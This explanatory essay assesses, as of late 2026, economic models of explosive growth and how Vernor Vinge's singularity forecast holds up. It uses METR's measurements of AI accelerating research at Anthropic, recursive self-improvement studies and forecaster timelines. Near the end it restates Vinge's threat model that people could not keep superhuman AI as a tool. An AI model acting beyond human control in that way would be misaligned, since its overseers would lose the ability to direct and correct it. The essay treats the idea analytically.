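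Hanson's account suggests when to expect the next jump in growth, though it doesn't predict that growth will become infinite. Growing by a factor of 250 takes about eight doublings, or 120 years at the industrial pace, so a new phase could begin this century. The earlier jumps made growth about 250 and 60 times faster. Jumps of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" such a change, and two past transitions are too few to predict the date of a third.

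David Roodman used the hyperbola again in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Earlier authors had fitted a single smooth curve and treated wars, plagues and lucky inventions as errors. Roodman built chance into the growth process itself, so that a bad century leaves a smaller economy for the next century to grow from. He fitted this model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and then simulated it forward many times. In half of the runs, output had become infinite by 2047.

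Roodman did not believe in infinite output either. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, and showed that adding natural resources to the model could turn the explosion into a collapse. He also noted that recent growth had been slower than his model predicted. World output grew by nearly 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 and has grown by little more than 3 per cent a year since. To follow even a simple hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2047, it would have to grow by about 5 per cent a year now and 10 per cent by 2037. Output seems to have left its hyperbolic path only about a decade after population growth peaked.

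### How good are the ancient figures?

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, challenged the whole approach in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Scholars estimate the world's population and output for dates as early as 5000 BC from sparse evidence, such as settlement sites and the area of farmland, and often fill the gaps with plausible guesses. The case for a hyperbola depends on these estimates, because the curve requires growth to have been already speeding up, very slowly, thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution.

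Garfinkel found no clear sign of steadily accelerating growth in the data before modern times. The data also fit a history in which growth was slow and irregular for millennia, then sped up once, over a few centuries around the Industrial Revolution. A hyperbola would appear to fit such a history well because most of the growth was recent. But a single acceleration with particular causes gives much less reason to expect another than a long pattern of acceleration would.

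Von Foerster's formula no longer fits the first half of the period it covers. For AD 1 it gives about 95 million people, while the United Nations figure that Johansen and Sornette used is about 300 million. In their figures the population then took more than 1,600 years to double, but under the formula it grows almost fivefold by 1600. The 7 per cent error that impressed readers in 1960 was measured against the estimates von Foerster had collected.

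Estimates of ancient output are even weaker. Johansen and Sornette took theirs from the economist Bradford DeLong, who had inferred early incomes partly from population growth. The output figures therefore depend partly on population, so it is not surprising when both series give the same date.

Successive forecasts also give different dates. Von Foerster's group predicted 2026 in 1960, Johansen and Sornette predicted 2052 in 2001, and Roodman predicted 2047 in 2020. They used different data and methods, so the comparison is rough, but a real singularity should become easier to date as it gets closer. The 2001 forecast was 26 years later than the 1960 forecast, even though researchers had 40 more years of data.

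Population growth certainly sped up over the long run. Bad data mainly make it harder to tell how smooth the acceleration was, and any date of convergence depends on that smoothness.

### Nordhaus looks for symptoms

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus studied the modern economy rather than ancient history. He worked out what signs would appear in it if computers were about to make growth explode, and then looked for them.

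The answer depends on how easily computers can replace everything else. Suppose an economy needs equal amounts of two services, such as calculation and nursing, and half its workers provide each. If computers take over all the calculation at no cost, every worker can become a nurse, and output doubles once. Faster computers then add nothing, because the amount of nursing limits output. But if people will buy more calculation in place of nursing, the part of the economy that improves fastest keeps expanding, and total growth speeds up without limit.

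In the second case, productivity growth should accelerate beforehand, income should shift from workers to the owners of machines and software, and the amount of capital per unit of output should rise. Nordhaus tested these predictions, mainly on American data, and most of the tests came out negative. Productivity growth had slowed. Capital's share of income had risen, as predicted, but so slowly that the trend would take about a century to reach the point of explosive growth. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

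These tests are fairer than curve-fitting because they look for a mechanism and could have given the opposite result. Their weakness is that their data predate the recent progress in artificial intelligence. If machines suddenly become able to do work that only people could do before, the rate at which computers replaced workers in the past will be a poor guide to the future rate. The tests would need to be repeated every few years, and productivity is the most important sign to watch.

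### Could machines restore the loop?

Artificial intelligence could restore the feedback loop that falling fertility broke. In Kremer's model, better technology supports a larger population, and more people produce more ideas, which improve technology further. If machines can do research, the extra output from better technology can go into building more machines, which then produce more ideas. This loop could also run much faster, because building a computer takes far less time than the twenty years it takes to raise a person.

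A very simple model shows how powerful it could be. Suppose machines do all the work, so that output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is again technology. If the economy invests a constant share s of its output in new machines and none wear out, then

dK/dt = s × A × K

The number of machines grows at the rate sA, so every improvement in technology, A, raises the growth rate. If A improves at a steady exponential pace, growth accelerates forever but output stays finite on every date. If the machines also do the research, so that more machines improve A faster, output in the model can become infinite on a finite date. In the standard versions, this happens even if ideas gradually become harder to find.

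That last point matters because ideas do seem to be getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This seriously slows growth if the researchers are human, but if they are machines that the economy can build in any number, it delays the explosion without necessarily preventing it.

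The doubtful assumption is that machines do *all* the work. Two recent economic models treat this assumption very differently. *GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, connects investment in computing power with the share of tasks that AI can perform. As automation spreads, companies earn more from it and buy more computers, which automate more tasks. In the model's standard runs, growth rises far above anything in economic history well before AI can do every task.

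Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are much more cautious in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They estimate how automation contributed to past American growth, then use the result to project a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth accelerates slowly in this model. Output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. Growth is held back by the bottleneck in Nordhaus's argument, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links". Even when machines do most tasks extremely well, the remaining human tasks limit total output.

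Both results follow from reasonable economics. They differ mainly on how quickly the last human tasks are automated and how much those tasks matter until then. Past automation may be a poor guide if AI can do almost any mental work. But most economies still depend on builders, nurses and drivers, and AI cannot replace them without many robots, which have to be built from physical materials.

If the loop restarts, the timing will depend on when machines can do that remaining work. Two thousand years of population figures contain no information about this, so even an AI explosion in the 2040s would not show that extrapolating the hyperbola was a valid way to predict the date.

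## How does Vinge's forecast stand in late 2026?

Vinge's forecast has partly failed and is partly still open. In 1993 he expected someone to create a greater-than-human intelligence by 2023. Nobody did, but the wider range of dates he gave runs to the end of 2030. Most of the signs he told people to look for are at least partly visible. People disagree most about the most important one, that machines have begun to speed up the making of better machines.

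### The deadlines

Vinge made his first prediction in two forms. In the abstract of his 1993 paper, he wrote that people would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by March 2023. In the body of the paper, he wrote that it would be created by then, and this stronger prediction was wrong.

The weaker form of the forecast deserves little credit because it is hard to test. Nobody can be sure what the means are until somebody has used them, so one could argue for almost any year that engineers already had them. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger language model than its predecessors, about two weeks before the thirty years ran out. If engineers eventually get a superhuman machine by running similar software on more chips, one could argue that they had the means in 2023.

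Vinge also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) mentions friends asking whether events were on schedule, and he kept the same window. He died in 2024. Good, whose argument Vinge had built on, did worse. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, and none was.

The passage of time alone should have lowered confidence in Vinge's window. Suppose that at the start of 2005 someone gave the event a 90 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the 26 years, and a 10 per cent chance of coming later or never. After 22 years without it, only about 14 of the 90 percentage points remain, compared with the 10 for later or never. The chance of it arriving by the end of 2030 has therefore fallen to 58 per cent, before considering any evidence about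 the machines.

### What would count as the event?

In 2007 Vinge defined the event as people creating, or becoming, beings who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". No known system meets this definition. The strongest case for a machine beyond human ability is probably in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by AI.

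Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct but denies that proving theorems is the main purpose of mathematics. He compares two nineteenth-century mathematicians. Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves fifth-degree equations, and Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI has yet to show that it can do what Galois did. He also doubts that the mind is purely physical, but his point about present systems doesn't depend on that.

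Vinge's 1993 list of routes is looser because it includes networks of computers together with their users. A laboratory whose researchers do most of their work through AI might qualify. The list is too vague to date anything, so the 2007 definition is the fairer test.

### Hardware and software

Vinge expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s if the singularity was not coming. On the whole, it did not level off. The fastest supercomputer of late 2024 was about 29 million times as fast as the fastest of June 1993, a doubling every 15 months. At that rate, computers would have closed the smallest gap Vinge's experts suggested, a factor of a thousand, by about 2006, and would close the largest, a factor of ten billion, in about 2035. Data centres built for AI do many more operations per second, but less precise ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

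Part of the levelling off did happen. The clock speed of ordinary processors almost stopped rising around 2005, and engineers have since gained speed mainly by putting many simple units side by side. This partly matches the future without a singularity that Vinge sketched in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), where simple, large structures such as memory keep improving after other hardware stalls. But programmers found a use for such hardware in neural networks, which learn from examples and run very well on many simple units.

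This also fits the sign Vinge proposed in 1998, that programmers would stop specifying exactly what a system does. Developers train a language model instead of writing rules for how it answers questions, then run experiments to find out what it can do.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures what they can do by their "time horizon". It records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and more than five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It could not be more exact because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

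The forum post *METR Time Horizons* interprets the January figures as growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies have been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power that they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and they cannot do so for long. A share that started at 1 per cent and rose tenfold a year would reach 100 per cent after two years. METR's ceiling now makes it difficult to check whether growth has slowed.

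A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take a person two working days. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which much real work lacks. But the software is plainly not failing in the way Vinge described in his Age of Failed Dreams scenario, where customers see no reason to buy faster computers.

### Jobs and the spread of ideas

Vinge's test for jobs was persistent unemployment, rather than people moving from one kind of work to another. Evidence of such unemployment is weak. In August 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers, but they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

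That gap could be an early stage of what Vinge expected. He thought a smaller and smaller elite would do the productive work, and beginners would presumably lose their jobs first. The gap could also mean that young people are choosing other occupations, a cause his test excludes. He also expected research organisations to stop being short of scientists, but the AI companies, which have the best systems, are still hiring researchers.

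It is even harder to say whether ideas spread faster. Vinge predicted in 1993 that the notion of the singularity would become commonplace. It has, since the heads of AI companies now discuss it in public, but this took about forty years from his column in *Omni*. News does travel quickly. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of human extinction, his posts had more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman. But views don't show how many people accepted the warning, and no one seems to have measured the spread of radical ideas in the same way in 1993 and 2026.

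### Are machines speeding up the making of machines?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company had also said that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May. Vinge's argument depends on the work getting faster, which these figures don't measure.

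The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They relied partly on an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, which amounts to about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year.

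The estimated speed-up depends on what one counts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the company's later estimate of 1.7 and explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) highlights the lower figures in METR's report.

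| Estimate of Anthropic's pace | Multiple of its earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

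METR warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. It also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later years look better by comparison. The figure is lower when other companies' models are included, which would fit the explanation that Anthropic had a slow period.

METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If we simply take 80 per cent of the extra pace, a company moving at 1.9 times its old speed would be moving at about 1.7 times with AI's contribution alone. This makes METR's result easier to reconcile with Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, which found no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. By early November, however, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling plausibly attributable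 to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met that definition. She works at METR but did not take part in the study.

Readers of METR's report cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals, saying the details would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

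Both are reasons for caution, but METR has not simply repeated the company's claims. It accepts no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

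Other sceptics think spending is the real cause of the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. But experiments and AI assistants also need computing power, so the two explanations may overlap.

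### Does the feedback sustain itself?

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the work that researchers get done. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two or three times as fast. In a simple model, finding better methods depends equally on computing power for experiments and on research labour:

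progress in methods = c × √(experimental computing × research labour)

where c is a constant. With the same computing power, doubling this progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas go first. Anthropic's staff say they work about 12 times as fast with its best internal model, which seems to agree, but METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence.

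Her calculation is both impressive and discouraging. If doubling the pace once takes about ten times the labour, doubling it again would take at least another fourfold increase, and probably more. The feedback Vinge described becomes explosive only if better machines supply that extra labour faster than the problems get harder.

In a made-up example, Anthropic has moved at twice its old pace since October 2025, and its pace doubles again each time it makes as much progress as used to take two years. The first two years' worth of progress takes one year, the next takes six months, the next takes three, and the series converges in October 2027. If the pace instead stays at twice the old one, there is no such date. METR found one clear change of pace, which is consistent with both cases. It saw no obvious bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks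 several times and isn't confident.

In September 2026 the economist Tom Cunningham and his colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Wen (2026) surveyed published research in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and reached a similar conclusion: AI systems can retain useful modifications to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at finding the next one, but the studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates. Both judgements came before METR's report, and published research could easily lag behind what companies do in private.

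Klainerman makes the same distinction with an analogy to a living cell. Chemists can produce many of a cell's components, but nobody has assembled them into a cell that sustains itself, and reactions that work separately sometimes fail together. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, has improved algorithms used in training its own underlying model, which is one component of self-improvement. Like the cell's components, several such successes need not add up to runaway self-improvement. The analogy is weaker as a forecast, because people can fill the gaps in AI research, whereas a cell has to sustain itself without help.

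People still fill those gaps. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. In a second essay on 30 November, he wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The two statements are compatible if the first is about AI helping human researchers and the second is about AI replacing them. Only replacement would clearly be the process Good had in mind.

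### Could people delay it past 2030?

Vinge thought competition would defeat any attempt to hold the technology back. Events in late 2026 are a small test of this. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop a stronger one. He also asked Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

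Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, and that the company kept releasing products during it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that other companies had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, but that President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with it. So far Vinge's pessimism looks justified, and a six-week delay would make little difference to a forecast with four years left.

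A compulsory wait between generations of models would matter more. If each generation had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most four to six a year, however capable the models became. That would rule out an infinite number of improvements by a fixed date, though 16 to 24 generations by the end of 2030 might still be enough for Vinge's event.

### When forecasters expect it

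Forecasters give dates from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Source | What is supposed to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, as a naive extrapolation | Superintelligence | By late 2027 |
| Benjamin Todd, extending Anthropic's figures | Near-complete automation of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | An AI researcher that can advance the field | March 2028 |
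| Metaculus, a forecasting site, in July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, in July 2026 | A general AI that also passes harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

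Superintelligence in Cotra's extrapolation is the closest to Vinge's event, but her date for it is conditional on the acceleration compounding. The experts' definition comes next, since it covers nearly all intellectual work, although a machine could meet it and still be worse than the best people. An automated AI researcher might cause Vinge's event without being a superintelligence itself, because it could be superhuman at designing machines and mediocre at everything else. The easier Metaculus question is further still from what he meant.

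The surveys also predate METR's report, which surprised many specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. People who also underestimated the speedup should probably move their forecasts earlier. But progress at one company on tasks that are easy to check doesn't establish when machines will surpass people at everything, and Klainerman expects major new ideas in AI to come from humans for the foreseeable future.

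On this evidence, Vinge's event could plausibly arrive by the end of 2030, which seemed much less likely when he restated the window in 2010. But the fact that the signs are moving toward it is not enough to make it probable. The jobs sign is faint, and most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the feedback is not public.

### Would a hit confirm his argument?

Vinge based his dates largely on the trend in hardware and a guess about the brain's computing power. The guesses he reported differed by a factor of ten million, so if the event does come before 2030, he will have been right partly by luck. Many other people have also predicted when thinking machines would arrive, and with enough different dates, one is likely to be right by chance. Vinge would still deserve credit for seeing that progress in AI would depend heavily on faster hardware, as it has.

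Vinge's argument was mainly about what would happen after the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence. He claimed that it would make progress much faster, that people would be unable to keep it as a tool, and that the human era would end soon after. He could be right about the date and wrong about these consequences. A superhuman machine might appear in 2029, within the period he forecast, but the time needed to run experiments and build factories might hold back progress for years, while people continued to decide what the machine worked on.

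Vinge's argument could be right even if his date is wrong. If machines took over AI research in 2035 and progress then sped up with every generation, without people adding labour or computing power at a faster rate, that would be five years too late for his forecast. It would still support his argument far better than superhuman AI arriving in 2029 without such acceleration.
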